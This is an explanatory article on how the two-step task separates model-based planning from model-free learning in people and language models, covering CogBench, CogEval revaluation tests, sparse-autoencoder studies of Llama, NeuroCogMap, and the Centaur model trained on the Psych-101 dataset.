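| Spaceships | 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

In both story versions, the interaction coefficient was 5.9 times as large as in Kool and colleagues' data. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) conclude in the full study, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, that people given more detailed instructions make mainly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence.

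They also simulated planners with a wrong idea of the task, and the standard analyses classified these planners as mixtures. One type assumed that choosing a particular first-stage symbol halved the value of whatever came next. Another learned quickly from outcomes after common transitions (a learning rate of 0.8) and slowly after rare ones (0.2).

The uneven learner looks like a mixture of planning and model-free learning because its learning rate is 0.8 after common transitions and 0.2 after rare ones. With 70/30 odds, a change in a planet's value shifts the difference between the two ships' values by 0.4 times as much. Compared with finding nothing, treasure therefore favours staying by 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 after a common transition and switching by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 after a rare one. The average of these two effects favours staying by 0.12, which an analyst would take for model-free learning.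 For a planner with a learning rate of 0.5 throughout, the effects are +0.20 and −0.20, which average zero. The interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, is 0.40 for both learners.

Akam and colleagues found a related effect in a planner that keeps revising its estimate of the ships' routes. If it gives most weight to the latest flight, it will take the same ship again after a rewarded rare transition, because its new estimate makes that ship likely to return to the same planet. The overall effect of reward on its choices then becomes larger than the interaction between reward and transition type. A language model that gives too much weight to the last line of the diary could look partly model-free for the same reason.

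Reward still had some effect in the spaceship version. Feher da Silva and Hare doubt that this effect came from model-free learning, because it was about as large when the next trial showed different first-stage pictures with the same meaning. A simple model-free learner attaches value to the picture it chose, so its preference shouldn't carry over to a new picture.

The claim that people are almost wholly model-based is still disputed. Another group repeated the carpet experiment with 59 people, the same improved instructions and a preregistered analysis plan. They again found a mixture of model-based and model-free behavior, with a clearly smaller interaction and lower weights than in the original study. Excluding people who failed a question about the instructions made no meaningful difference. So the instructions probably matter a great deal, but misunderstanding may not explain all of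 the apparently model-free choices.

### "Above human level"

If the people behind CogBench's human score of 1 had played like Kool and colleagues' group, the average player given the story instructions would score about 5.9 on the same scale. A language model scoring 3 would then be three times as model-based as the CogBench group but only about half as model-based as players given the story instructions. Given the weaker replication, 5.9 may be too high, but even a much smaller effect of the instructions could change whether a model appears more or less model-based than people.

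What the people had read therefore matters. The fairest comparison would give them the same text and the same 20 rounds per game as the language models. Asking them a few questions afterwards would show who had understood the text.

Even then, the human average would not be an upper limit on what people can do. Planning earns people almost no extra reward in the original task, and *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) argues that people plan more or less depending on the demands of the environment. People can also know the transitions without using them to choose. In *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, players had to move the cursor down the screen to reveal the second stage, so they could save time by heading for where they expected the next picture. Their movements showed that they had learned the transitions, even when their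 choices did not look model-based.

An average also combines very different players. At least a quarter of Kool and colleagues' group had a fitted weight of about zero, while another quarter had weights of 0.66 or more. When GPT-4 scores above the human average, it may still score below many of the people in it. CogBench gives a single figure for human performance, so readers can't tell how many.

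## Tests that go beyond stay probabilities

A latent-state player and a planner make nearly the same choices as long as the ships' routes stay the same, so their stay probabilities will look much alike. An experimenter can learn more by changing the task partway through, examining the network's internal activity, or having the language model write out its reasons before it chooses.

### Changing a reward or a route

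A revaluation test changes a reward or a transition after learning and checks whether the player's first-stage choice changes immediately. The player has to find out about the change without making the first-stage choice again, or it could learn the new result by trial and error, which takes no planning.

In 2023, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues turned such tests into text in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*. In one of their prompts, a lobby leads to room 1 and room 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where a chest holds $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where a chest holds $50. The player has tried each route once and should now pick room 2.

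In reward revaluation, the player starts in room 3, walks to room 5 and finds $100. It then starts in room 4 and finds the chest in room 6 unchanged. In transition revaluation, the chests keep their original amounts, but room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5. Either change makes room 1 the better choice, although the player hasn't visited room 1 or room 2 since the change.

Three kinds of player would value the two rooms as follows (room 1 first):

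| What the player stores | Before the change | $100 in room 5 | Doors swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each door and each chest | $10, $50 | $100, $50 | $50, $10 |
| What each lobby choice has earned | $10, $50 | $10, $50 | $10, $50 |
| Where each lobby choice ends up | $10, $50 | $100, $50 | $10, $50 |

The player in the top row plans, so it switches to room 1 after either change. A player that stores only earnings keeps choosing room 2 until it goes back through the lobby doors and sees the new results. The player in the bottom row uses a "successor representation", a record of which places tend to follow each choice. It can combine this record with new rewards immediately, but it has to walk the route again to learn that it ends somewhere else.

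The latent-state player also passes the reward test, because it can learn which planet is good by landing there directly. Its habits fail when the routes change, so transition revaluation rules out more alternatives than the reward test does.

A player that switches rooms whenever the prompt mentions a change would pass both tests, because the right answer in these examples always moves from room 2 to room 1. A good control is a change that shouldn't affect the choice, such as raising the $10 in room 5 to $20, after which a planner would stay with room 2.

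The older devaluation tests, which put rats off a food by making them ill, are harder to copy. A language model can't get ill, so the experimenter would have to tell it that one kind of treasure has become worthless.

### Revaluation with spaceships

The two-step task allows the same test if the player can land on a planet without first choosing a ship. Suppose each planet has one alien, and the alien on red gives treasure 80% of the time and the one on purple 20%. With the usual 70/30 odds, the blue ship is worth 0.62 and the green ship 0.38, and a model-free learner's stored values will settle near those numbers. The player then lands on red several times and learns that the alien there no longer gives anything.

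A planner now values blue at 0.06 and green at 0.14, so it switches to green. The stored values stay at 0.62 and 0.38. A player that mixes the planned and stored values and takes the ship with the higher result switches only if its model-based weight is above 0.75. Failing this version therefore doesn't show that a player never plans. If the purple alien also improves to 80%, the planned values become 0.24 and 0.56, and a weight above 0.43 is enough.

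Only the first choice of ship after the change is informative. If a model-free learner with a learning rate of 0.5 takes blue once more and finds nothing, its value for blue drops to 0.31 and it switches too. An experimenter therefore needs many games with different diaries, and should ask for a single choice in each without reporting the outcome.

### CogEval's results

Momennejad and colleagues applied CogEval, a general procedure for testing cognitive abilities in language models, to planning. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, davinci-003, Bard, Claude-1, Cohere-xlarge, LLaMA-13B and Alpaca-7B. The prompts used six layouts of connected places or items, with versions about space, social ties and relations between objects. The 15 tasks included revaluation, shortcuts and detours, and each ran at three temperatures. The three OpenAI models answered each prompt 30 times per temperature and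 the other five only once, so the results for those five are less precise.

The models did well on some of the simpler layouts, where remembering a route was enough. On others, they invented connections or went in loops. The layout contributed most to the statistical model of their performance (a chi-squared of 3,432), followed by which language model was answering (2,358), the task (2,080) and the subject matter (304). All four figures come with 11 degrees of freedom, even though the factors have different numbers of levels, so they are best treated as a rough ranking.

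Momennejad and colleagues conclude that their results don't support the idea that planning emerges in language models without special training. They suggest that the models may lack an understanding of how the places are connected. But a model could also represent each connection correctly and then make mistakes when combining them into a long route. The researchers cite earlier work in which MuZero and other game-playing agents built around a learned model of their environment failed at reward revaluation, so having such a model doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it when something changes.

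The eight models are now several generations old, so their failures are mainly of historical interest. The prompts also differ from the two-step task in that a model reads about one trip along each route and then answers, without having made any choices or built up a preference over many rounds.

### Reading about a change and acting on it

A prompt that announces a change tests reading as well as planning. To answer the transition question, a model has to find the sentence about room 3, recognise that it replaces the earlier description, and connect it to the sentence about room 1. If the model fails, it may have missed the update or understood it but not used it.

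The experimenter can check whether the model misread the prompt by giving separate copies of it a factual question, such as where room 3 leads now or how much money is in room 5. Separate copies are needed because the question could remind the model to use the fact. If a model answers the factual questions correctly but still picks the wrong room, misreading is an unlikely explanation. It also helps to compare an explicit announcement of the change with a version in which the player sees it only in new diary entries.

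Newer models can also keep relying on an earlier statement after the evidence has changed. In *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies* (Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt, 2026), four language models played rock-paper-scissors. On each of 80 trials, the model chose whether to play against Sam or Alex. One opponent, such as Sam, was the better choice for the first 40 trials, with a 70% chance of winning, and then the odds reversed. Some prompts included a rule at the start, such as the remark that Sam was "not very good at this game".

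With the rule, all four models adapted too little when the odds reversed. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast barely adapted, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash adapted more. Extended reasoning had a limited effect that varied between models.

The models kept choosing opponents and seeing the results, so this wasn't a revaluation test, and even a simple model-free learner would eventually have switched. But the study shows how a model might fail a revaluation test for reasons unrelated to stored action values. If the instructions give each ship's usual route and the routes later change, a model may keep planning with the old routes because it relies on the instructions.

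### Prediction errors inside Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of reinforcement learning in the internal activity of Llama 3 70B. Each of the model's 80 layers represents every token as a list of 8,192 numbers, and a single number often helps represent several unrelated concepts. The researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders to rebuild this activity from a limited number of active features, hoping that each feature would have a clearer meaning.

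They compared these features with temporal-difference errors, which are prediction errors that include expectations about the next state:

error = reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (value of the action taken)

The discount factor γ, here 0.99, slightly reduces the weight of later rewards. In the two-step task, this kind of error occurs when a player reaches a planet that is better or worse than expected, even before meeting an alien.

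The first task resembled the two-step task but had no rare transitions. Llama went left to an apple or right to an orange, then chose left or right again and received a fixed number of points. It played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds. Llama did much better than chance and often found the best route, while a smaller version with 8 billion parameters did not.

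A learner that used temporal-difference errors predicted Llama's choices better than one based only on immediate points (a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 against 2,864). A model that only repeated earlier choices predicted them worse than chance. Demircan and colleagues didn't include a planner in this comparison, and because the task had no rare transitions, it would have been hard to distinguish a planner from the temporal-difference learner.

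One feature in block 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the learner's prediction errors. That accounts for about a third of the variation, but it was the best match from a search through all the blocks, so chance may have inflated it. The researchers got stronger evidence by setting this feature to zero before each choice, which made Llama play worse and made its choices less like the learner's. Setting the least correlated feature in the same block to zero did not make Llama's choices less like the learner's. But that feature may have little effect on anything, so a better control would have been a feature that was equally active but unrelated to prediction errors.

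The second task was a five-by-five grid in which Llama predicted the moves of 50 simulated learners. It predicted them better when the prompt gave the true rewards than when the rewards were random. Switching off four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the prediction errors reduced its accuracy, while switching off four control features had little effect. Because Llama was predicting the learners' choices, the features may describe the learners' values rather than how Llama itself chooses.

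The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through 15 words arranged in three groups and predicted the next word. Each word had four possible successors, so the highest possible accuracy was 25%, and Llama reached 24.3%. Its features matched a successor representation better than they matched a table of individual transitions (correlations of 0.62 and 0.49). Switching off the feature that best matched the prediction errors reduced Llama's accuracy to 18.9%, compared with the 7% expected from random guessing.

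### Do prediction errors rule out planning?

Prediction errors don't distinguish a planner from a model-free learner, because both can use them. In the hybrid model, prediction errors update the alien values that planning relies on, so switching them off would harm a planner as much as a model-free learner. Daw and colleagues found prediction-error signals in people's brains that reflected both model-based and model-free values.

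The learning model that Demircan and colleagues used also blurs the distinction. It averaged errors over several remembered transitions instead of using only the latest one. In the apple-and-orange task it used the last four transitions, or two rounds, which the researchers chose because it fitted well. In the other tasks it used the whole history. A learner that revisits old transitions can use a newly discovered reward to update the value of an earlier choice without making that choice again, so with a long enough memory it could pass a reward revaluation test.

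A version of the task with rare transitions would give clearer evidence. If a feature mainly credits the ship for the treasure that followed, switching it off should reduce the overall effect of reward on staying but leave the interaction between reward and transition unchanged. If the feature updates the model's reward estimate for each planet, switching it off should also reduce the interaction.

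### How Llama and other models store connections

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested for a cognitive map, which planning also requires. They gave 11 openly available models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families two facts and asked about a third that followed from them. For example, if Alice's daughter is Beth and Beth's daughter is Carol, then Carol is Alice's granddaughter. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually infer the third fact, even with random three-letter names.

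The researchers then tested whether a model works out Carol's place in the family while reading, or stores the two facts and combines them when needed. They recorded the model's internal states for a second prompt, in which Beth was Alice's mother and Carol was therefore Alice's sister. They copied the states for "has daughter Carol" into the first prompt and asked how Carol was related to Alice.

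If those states had contained Carol's final place in the family, the model should have answered "sister". The answers generally fitted "granddaughter", so the model seems to have combined the first prompt's link between Alice and Beth with the copied link between Beth and Carol. In some cases, mostly in family trees, the answers instead moved towards the second prompt.

Qin and colleagues also edited the links. When they replaced a small part of the stored information, models answered that Beth was Alice's daughter but that Beth's mother was Daisy. A model whose answers change in this way must be using the stored links, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation.

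A player needs this kind of storage to pass transition revaluation, because a change to one link changes every answer that depends on it. The finding also weakens CogEval's suggestion that language models may not grasp such connections, at least for larger recent models and short chains. However, the prompts stated every link outright and involved no rewards. The study shows that these models can combine links when asked, but a player in the two-step task would also have to estimate the links from flights and decide to use them.

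The result seems to conflict with the match between Llama's features and a successor representation. But one task was a long random walk in which the next word was always a direct neighbour, and the other was a pair of sentences followed by a question about an indirect link. A model may well store connections differently in the two cases.

### NeuroCogMap and the human data

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used features from sparse autoencoders on a larger scale. The researchers sorted the features of Google's small language model Gemma2-2B into 270 groups that respond to similar texts, and did the same for two other models. Increasing a group's activity tended to shift the model's answers towards the function the researchers had assigned to that group. In one test, adjusting a few groups raised the rate at which Gemma2-2B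 refused harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%. None of these findings comes from the two-step task.

Researchers gave Gemma2-2B written records of people's two-step trials and used its internal activity to predict the brain scans of ten players. The average correlation was 0.355, compared with 0.339 for BERT, an older language model, and 0.344 for the best alternative. Gemma2-2B made no choices in the task, so these results can't show whether it plans.

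Sun and colleagues also tried to improve the hybrid learning model. They selected people whose choices a language model predicted better than the hybrid model did, and gave summaries of the language model's active feature groups to GPT-5.2, which proposed new mechanisms. For comparison, GPT-5.2 also proposed mechanisms from the behavioural data alone. They fitted all three models to people left out of this search and scored them with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower is better.

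AIC adds 2 points per parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is stricter and adds about 5.5 points for a person with 250 choices and 6 for one with 400, the averages in the two datasets. The BIC columns below convert the published AIC scores on that basis:

| Learning model | Parameters | AIC, first dataset | AIC, second dataset | BIC, first dataset | BIC, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
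| Hybrid | 5 | 268.8 | 478.3 | 286 | 498 |
| Extended from behaviour alone | 18 | 268.7 | 473.5 | 332 | 545 |
| Extended with NeuroCogMap | 24 | 262.5 | 466.0 | 347 | 562 |

The NeuroCogMap version has the best AIC and the worst BIC in both datasets. The researchers refitted all 24 parameters to each new person's choices and then scored the model on those same choices, so extra flexibility could account for some of the improvement. Accurate predictions of choices not used in the fit would be more convincing.

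Several of the new mechanisms clearly describe human players, such as those for missed responses and a kind of fatigue that builds up after them. A language model that answers every question has no missed responses to explain. The language model's features were useful for suggesting ideas about people, but the result shouldn't count as evidence that a language model uses the same mechanisms.

### What written reasoning adds

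Suppose the ships have the neutral names Q and E, and a language model writes, "Q usually flies to blue. The treasure was on red, so I'll take E." Unlike the letter E alone, this answer lets the experimenter check the claim about Q against the diary and see whether a wrong choice came from miscounting the flights or from drawing the wrong conclusion. If a model repeatedly gets the routes right when the instructions don't reveal them, it can evidently estimate them from the flights.

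A language model writes its answer from left to right, so an explanation can influence the choice only if it comes first. Even then, the model may already have been going to pick E for another reason, such as a preference for the letter, and written an explanation to match. It has probably seen many explanations of sensible planning in training, perhaps including descriptions of this task.

Editing the text is a better test. The experimenter can keep the diary the same, change the written sentence to "Q usually flies to red", delete the conclusion, and let the model continue. If it now chooses Q, the sentence influenced the choice. If it still chooses E, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the sentence or checked the diary and noticed the error. A diary in which both ships have flown equally often to each planet avoids this problem because it doesn't contradict either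 version of the sentence.

A hidden cue can test whether a model's written reasons are complete. The experimenter could list the better ship first in every round and then reverse the order. If the model starts choosing badly while still writing about routes, its written reasons have left out something that affected its choices.

Even when a model's written reasoning influences its choice, writing may change the process under study. Qin and colleagues point out that a model can retrieve information from its own written reasoning as it does from the prompt, so it may revise its map as it writes. Models' higher scores on CogBench with written reasoning fit this idea. A model might plan when it writes and do something else when it must answer with a single letter, so each way of answering needs its own test.

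### A combined protocol

1. Give the ships neutral names, pair them with the planets at random in each game, and don't reveal the routes. Run games long enough for a player to learn the routes from the diary, and simulate planners, model-free learners and latent-state players on the same games for comparison.

2. Near the end of each game, make several copies of the diary. Leave one unchanged. In the others, change a planet's reward, swap the ships' routes, or make a change that shouldn't affect the choice. Report swapped routes through an announcement in some copies and through flights without the player in others. Ask for one choice of ship and give no feedback.

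3. Use further copies to ask where each ship flies now and which planet is better. Analyse the choices separately for games in which the model answers these questions correctly.

4. Repeat the test with written reasoning before the choice. Edit the sentence about the routes in some copies and see whether the choice follows it.

5. If the model's internal activity is accessible, find the features or stored links that carry the routes in one set of games. In a new set, exchange the route information between two copies that differ only in their routes, and make an equally large change to unrelated activity as a control.

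A planner should switch ships when the reward change or the new routes make the other ship better, and stay when the change is irrelevant. Exchanging the route information in step 5 should also reverse its choice, but the control change should not. If a model passes only the reward change, a latent-state habit or a successor representation would explain its choices as well as planning would. If it passes the route change only when it writes out its reasoning before choosing, the result supports planning with written reasoning but doesn't show how it chooses without it.

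## Training a model to predict human choices: Centaur

The tests so far examine the choices a language model makes as a player. Centaur instead reads the record of a person's session and predicts which key that person pressed next. It can also play a whole game, with its predictions serving as choices, and researchers can then calculate its model-based score in the usual way. But the score needs a different interpretation, because Centaur learned to choose by copying people.

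### The precursor

In *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, published the same year as their GPT-3 study, Binz and Schulz (2023) fine-tuned language models on data from psychology experiments. The resulting models described people's behaviour better than traditional cognitive models did in two areas of decision-making. Their internal activity also contained the information needed to model individual people. After fine-tuning on several tasks, the models could predict what people did in a task that was not in the training data. This last result suggested that a much larger collection of experiments might produce a general model of human choice.

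### Psych-101

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built such a collection, Psych-101. It contains 160 experiments, 60,092 participants, 10,681,650 choices and about 254 million tokens of text. According to the preprint, *Centaur*, the researchers wrote out each experiment by hand, and only used experiments that had public trial-by-trial data and could be turned into text without losing much information. Each text contains the instructions and one person's complete session.

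The two-step task is a small part of this. The supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* lists three datasets:

| People | Choices | Version in the printed example |
|---|---|---|
| 181 | 52,861 | Two pairs of ships, one alien per planet, and some rounds in which treasure counts five times |
| 367 | 67,041 | Two pairs of ships, one alien per planet, treasure or antimatter |
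| 139 | 55,878 | One pair of ships, two aliens per planet, treasure or junk |

Together they contain 687 people and 175,780 choices, or about 1.6% of all the choices in Psych-101. Only the third example has rare transitions. In the other two, a ship reaches the same planet every time the person takes it, as in the version that Kool and colleagues designed to reward planning. (Each of these two datasets combines two experiments, so some of their players may have faced rare transitions.)

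The ships are named with single letters, which differ from one example to the next. The instructions leave out where each ship goes. A model reading these records therefore can't use the shortcut that the ships' names provide in CogBench, or learn in training that a certain letter belongs with a certain planet.

### What the training counts

The few parameters that Binz and colleagues trained on top of Llama 3.1 70B are in small components called low-rank adapters, which they added to its layers. A layer of the original network multiplies its input X by a large table of numbers, W. With an adapter, the output becomes:

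Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

L₁ and L₂ are two narrow tables, and α sets how much they contribute. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it contains about 67 million numbers, while L₁, with 8 columns, and L₂, with 8 rows, together contain about 131,000. Across the whole network, the adapters add roughly 100 million parameters, an increase of 0.15%. Training took about five days on one graphics processor and went through the data once, because longer training led to overfitting.

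Language models normally learn by predicting every token of a text. Centaur's training counted only the errors on tokens that recorded a human response. Suppose a person is choosing between ships S and C, and the model gives S a probability of 80%. If the person pressed S, the error is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. If the person pressed C, it is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. Training then adjusts the adapters to make the recorded key more likely. The planets, the treasure and the instructions are still part of the model's input, but errors in predicting them don't count.

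Psych-101 has about 24 tokens per choice. If every response were a single token, only about 4% of the text would count towards training. (Some responses are longer, so the true share is somewhat higher.)

This training does not reward Centaur for finding treasure. It makes the person's choice more probable even when the person takes the worse ship. It also does not directly reward knowing the routes, so keeping track of them helps Centaur in training only where it helps predict what the person will press.

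### Predicting the next choice

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the remaining 10%. For the two-step task, this means that roughly 69 people provided the test. Centaur saw each person's earlier choices and results and had to predict the next key. The measure was the average negative log-likelihood per choice, which the preprint gives for each task. The table also converts it into the probability that the model gave to a typical choice:

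| Predictor | Average error | Probability of a typical choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.500 | 61% |
| Hybrid learning model | 0.604 | 55% |
| Llama without fine-tuning | 0.608 | 54% |
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |

Centaur has a substantial lead on this task, but even without any fine-tuning, Llama did about as well as the hybrid model. Across all the experiments, the average error was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.56 for the specialised cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, but the table in the preprint shows two exceptions, a grammar test and the horizon task.

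The comparison is not entirely fair to the hybrid model, because the researchers fitted a single set of its parameters to everyone in the training data. The hybrid model therefore used the same model-based weight for every new person, while Centaur could use each person's earlier rounds to adjust its predictions to how they seemed to play.

That difference alone can have a large effect on prediction error. If half of the players in some situation stay with the same ship 80% of the time and the other half stay 40% of the time, a model with one setting for everyone can do no better than predict 60% for each player, for an average error of 0.67. A model that predicts 80% for players in the first half and 40% for those in the second has an average error of 0.59. The gap of almost 0.09 is close to Centaur's lead of 0.10, even though the second model's theory of learning need not be any better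 than the first's.

When Daw and colleagues fitted the hybrid model separately to each person, it gave a typical choice a probability of about 60%, nearly the same as Centaur's 61%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because they come from different people and the hybrid model was scored on the same choices it was fitted to. A better test would fit the hybrid model to each new person's first hundred rounds and then have both models predict the rest.

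The average also mixes choices of ships with choices of aliens, which involve no planning. A model could improve its average considerably by predicting alien choices better, for example by tracking how often a person returns to an alien that has just given a reward. A test of whether Centaur captures planning would use its error on ship choices alone, especially those after rare transitions.

We also don't know how low the error could go. Some of what people do is unpredictable, which sets a lower limit on the error. Binz and colleagues could estimate this limit for only two experiments, neither of them the two-step task. The limit is hard to estimate when each choice depends on earlier ones.

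### Letting Centaur play

A model can predict a person's next choice well and still imitate people poorly. Someone who has pressed S ten times in a row will probably press it again, so a model that has learned only this habit can predict well as long as it is given a real person's earlier choices. If it had to generate the whole session itself, it might get stuck on S.

Binz and colleagues ran open-loop simulations, in which Centaur's own choices are added to its input and affect what it does next. In the two-step task, some simulated sessions looked purely model-free, some purely model-based, and some mixed. The distribution of a model-based parameter across these sessions had two peaks, as it did for people. The parameter is probably the model-based weight of the hybrid model, since that is the model in the supplement.

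To predict people well, a network has to infer from the record what sort of person made the choices, as noted in the supplement. This is how one network with fixed parameters can behave like many different players. In an invented example of how this could produce a spread in behavior, half of the people in the training data are habitual players, who stay 90% of the time after a rare transition with treasure, and half are planners, who stay 20% of the time.

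At the start of a session, an ideal predictor has no information about whether the player is a planner or a habitual player, so it assigns a 55% probability to staying. If the player switches, they are then eight times as likely to be a planner as a habitual player, and the predictor lowers the probability of staying to 28% for the next time the situation arises. If the player stays, the predictor raises it to 77%.

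If the predictor plays the task itself, drawing its choices at random from these probabilities, its first choice will be close to 50/50. It then uses that choice as evidence about the player, so it tends to continue in the same way. After enough rounds, about half of the simulated sessions will look habitual and half will look planned.

A model that didn't capture the differences between people would have the same 55% probability of staying in every session. It would get the average right, but every session would look like the same mixed player. The two peaks are therefore evidence that Centaur reproduces these differences, which its average prediction error can't show.

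The evidence for the match in the two-step task is fairly informal, though. Binz and colleagues rely on the plot of the two distributions, without a test like the one they used for the horizon task. There, Centaur averaged 54.12 points and people averaged 52.78, and the test supported a difference of less than 3 points. A noisy fit can also push estimates of the weight towards 0 or 1 and create peaks where the true weights are spread more evenly. A parameter recovery test on sessions of the same length would show how often this happens.

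### Imitating a player who doesn't plan

Centaur is trained to predict human choices, so its model-based weight is not a reliable measure of how much Centaur itself plans. A strong chess player predicting a beginner's next move will often name a bad move, even if the strong player can see a better one. Likewise, a model trained on habitual players may predict habitual choices even if it can plan.

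Take the worked trial from the section on scoring, in which the player reached the other planet by a rare transition and found treasure there. With a β of 5, a purely model-free player then stayed with the same ship 78% of the time, while a pure planner stayed 45% of the time. Suppose researchers train a network only on the records of model-free players. These are its average errors on such trials:

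| What the network does | Predicted chance of staying | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the model-free player | 78% | 0.53 |
| Gives the planner's answer | 45% | 0.75 |

The network may well be able to infer that the other ship is now slightly better. Using that inference to predict the next choice would increase its error, so training pushes its prediction towards 78%. If the network then plays a whole game and a researcher fits the hybrid model to its choices, the weight will be near zero. If the training records had come from planners, the same network would have learned to predict 45%, and its weight would have been near one.

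The weight thus describes the people the network learned to imitate, or the kind of person the current record resembles, so a low weight in one of Centaur's sessions is very little evidence of whether Centaur can plan.

A high weight is somewhat more informative. Because the ships are labeled with arbitrary letters, a network has to get the routes from the record to imitate a planner after a rare transition. So the model-based sessions suggest that Centaur can combine routes and rewards at least some of the time. They don't prove it, because other strategies can also produce a high fitted weight, and a fit to a whole session may hide what happens on the few trials that matter.

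Transition revaluation would be a more direct test. A researcher could give Centaur the record of a player who has clearly been planning, add lines in which the ships' routes have changed, and see whether it predicts that the player will switch ships. Given a habitual player's record, it should predict that the player will carry on as before. Correct predictions in both cases would show that Centaur can work out the planned choice and can also predict when a person won't make it. A failure with the planner's record would be harder to interpret, since people may be slow to react to such a change.

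Imitation can limit performance in other tasks. In one experiment, people tried to predict how either another person or an artificial agent would act in simple economic games, and they found the agent harder to predict. When Binz and colleagues gave Centaur the same task, it predicted people correctly 64% of the time but the agent only 35% of the time. The researchers count this as a success because they wanted Centaur to behave like a person.

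Centaur's interaction coefficient on CogBench's two-step task was much closer to the human average than Llama's (z = 9.6), the clearest change among the ten behavioural measures. Its winnings on the task were only slightly higher, and chance could explain the difference (z = 1.46, P = 0.07). A coefficient can move closer to the human average by rising or falling, so this isn't evidence that the training taught Centaur to plan. Even a rise could come from reading the ships' names.

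### From spaceships to magic carpets

All the two-step records in Psych-101 use a spaceship story. To see whether Centaur had learned more than that story's vocabulary, Binz and colleagues tested it on the choices of people who had played the magic-carpet version in Hare and Feher da Silva's study. The supplement lists 24 people and 9,702 choices for this dataset.

| Predictor | Average error with carpets | Probability of a typical choice |
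|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Hybrid learning model | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama without fine-tuning | 0.63 | 53% |

Centaur's error on the carpet version was almost the same as its error on new people in the spaceship versions, so what it learned doesn't depend on words such as "spaceship" and "alien". But it may depend on the layout, since the carpet records follow nearly the same pattern as the spaceship records. Both present two options named by letters, record the key pressed, and continue with "You end up on" and the name of a place. Anything Centaur learned about how people repeat or alternate keys would carry over directly.

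The carpet instructions also state which carpet generally flies to which mountain, so Centaur doesn't have to discover the routes as it would in the spaceship version. The result is good evidence that Centaur can predict choices under a new cover story, but it doesn't test whether Centaur can learn the routes from experience.

The hybrid model was also at a disadvantage because its parameters came from a spaceship experiment, again with one set for everyone. People who play the carpet version seem to plan much more than those in Kool and colleagues' study. If the spaceship players resembled Kool and colleagues' group, the hybrid model's weight on planning was much too low for the carpet players. Centaur's predictions could adjust to signs of planning in a person's record, or perhaps to the fuller instructions. Fitting the hybrid model to some of the carpet players and testing it on the others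 would remove this problem.

The statistical tests treat all 9,702 choices as independent observations, although they come from only 24 people. The lead over Llama (0.63 − 0.51 = 0.12) is large enough that it probably holds for most of the 24, but comparing each person's average would be a safer test.

The carpet version changes the story but keeps the structure of the task. Binz and colleagues also tried experiments that differed more from the training data, including one with three options instead of two, one on logical reasoning, and six others. On average, Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama in all of them, but in one of the six the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.14). That experiment was a game in which players make long sequences of decisions, and it is arguably the closest of the six to planning. One such result isn't strong evidence of a weakness, but it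 is worth following up with other tasks that require looking several steps ahead.

### Brain activity during the task

Binz and colleagues also asked whether Centaur's internal activity could predict activity in people's brains. They used scans of 94 people who had each made about 300 choices in the two-step task. Some people did a version with the carpet story, and the others did an abstract version without carpets or spaceships. Psych-101 contains neither version.

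The researchers gave Centaur the written record of each person's session and saved its internal activity before each choice and after each result. They reduced this activity to fewer numbers that kept 95% of its variation. For each person and brain region, they fitted a linear regression that predicted the scan from these numbers. They fitted it on two blocks of the session and tested it on the third. The published average covers 11,374 measurements, which works out at 121 regions per person.

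Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's in every layer the researchers compared, and both did much better than the hybrid learning model. As a control, the researchers included a network of the same design with random parameters. This control matters because a large network gives the regression many numbers to use, and some of them may help predict the scans even if the network has learned nothing.

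The comparison with Llama is the most informative, because the two networks are the same size and were pretrained on the same text. Fine-tuning on people's choices made the network's activity a better predictor of brain activity, although the researchers never trained it on scans. The hybrid model's poor result is less surprising, because it represents the task with only a few values, while a language model's activity can also carry details such as which options were available and which stage of the round the player had reached.

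Centaur's predictions of brain activity were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and people made their choices with the right hand. Binz and colleagues suggest that this may simply reflect how well Centaur predicts the choices. A network that can predict which key someone will press can also predict activity in the part of the brain that controls the hand, however the person arrived at the decision.

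Centaur also predicted activity in the nucleus accumbens better than Llama and the hybrid model did, and the results were similar in the medial prefrontal cortex. The original study of these people had found signals of reward prediction error in the nucleus accumbens. A link with prediction errors doesn't distinguish planning from model-free learning, which was also true for the Llama features that Demircan and colleagues studied. One could look for planning by testing whether Centaur's internal activity predicts the scans beyond what the chosen key, the place and the reward explain, and whether it does so better in people with a high model-based weight.

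### Other kinds of fine-tuning, and Psych-201

If any extra training made a model better at predicting people, Centaur's success might owe little to Psych-101. To check this, Binz and colleagues tested three other post-trained versions of Llama: Nemotron, trained to follow instructions; Reflection, trained to reason; and Hermes, trained for several purposes, including role-play and long conversations. None of them predicted people's choices better than the base Llama model did.

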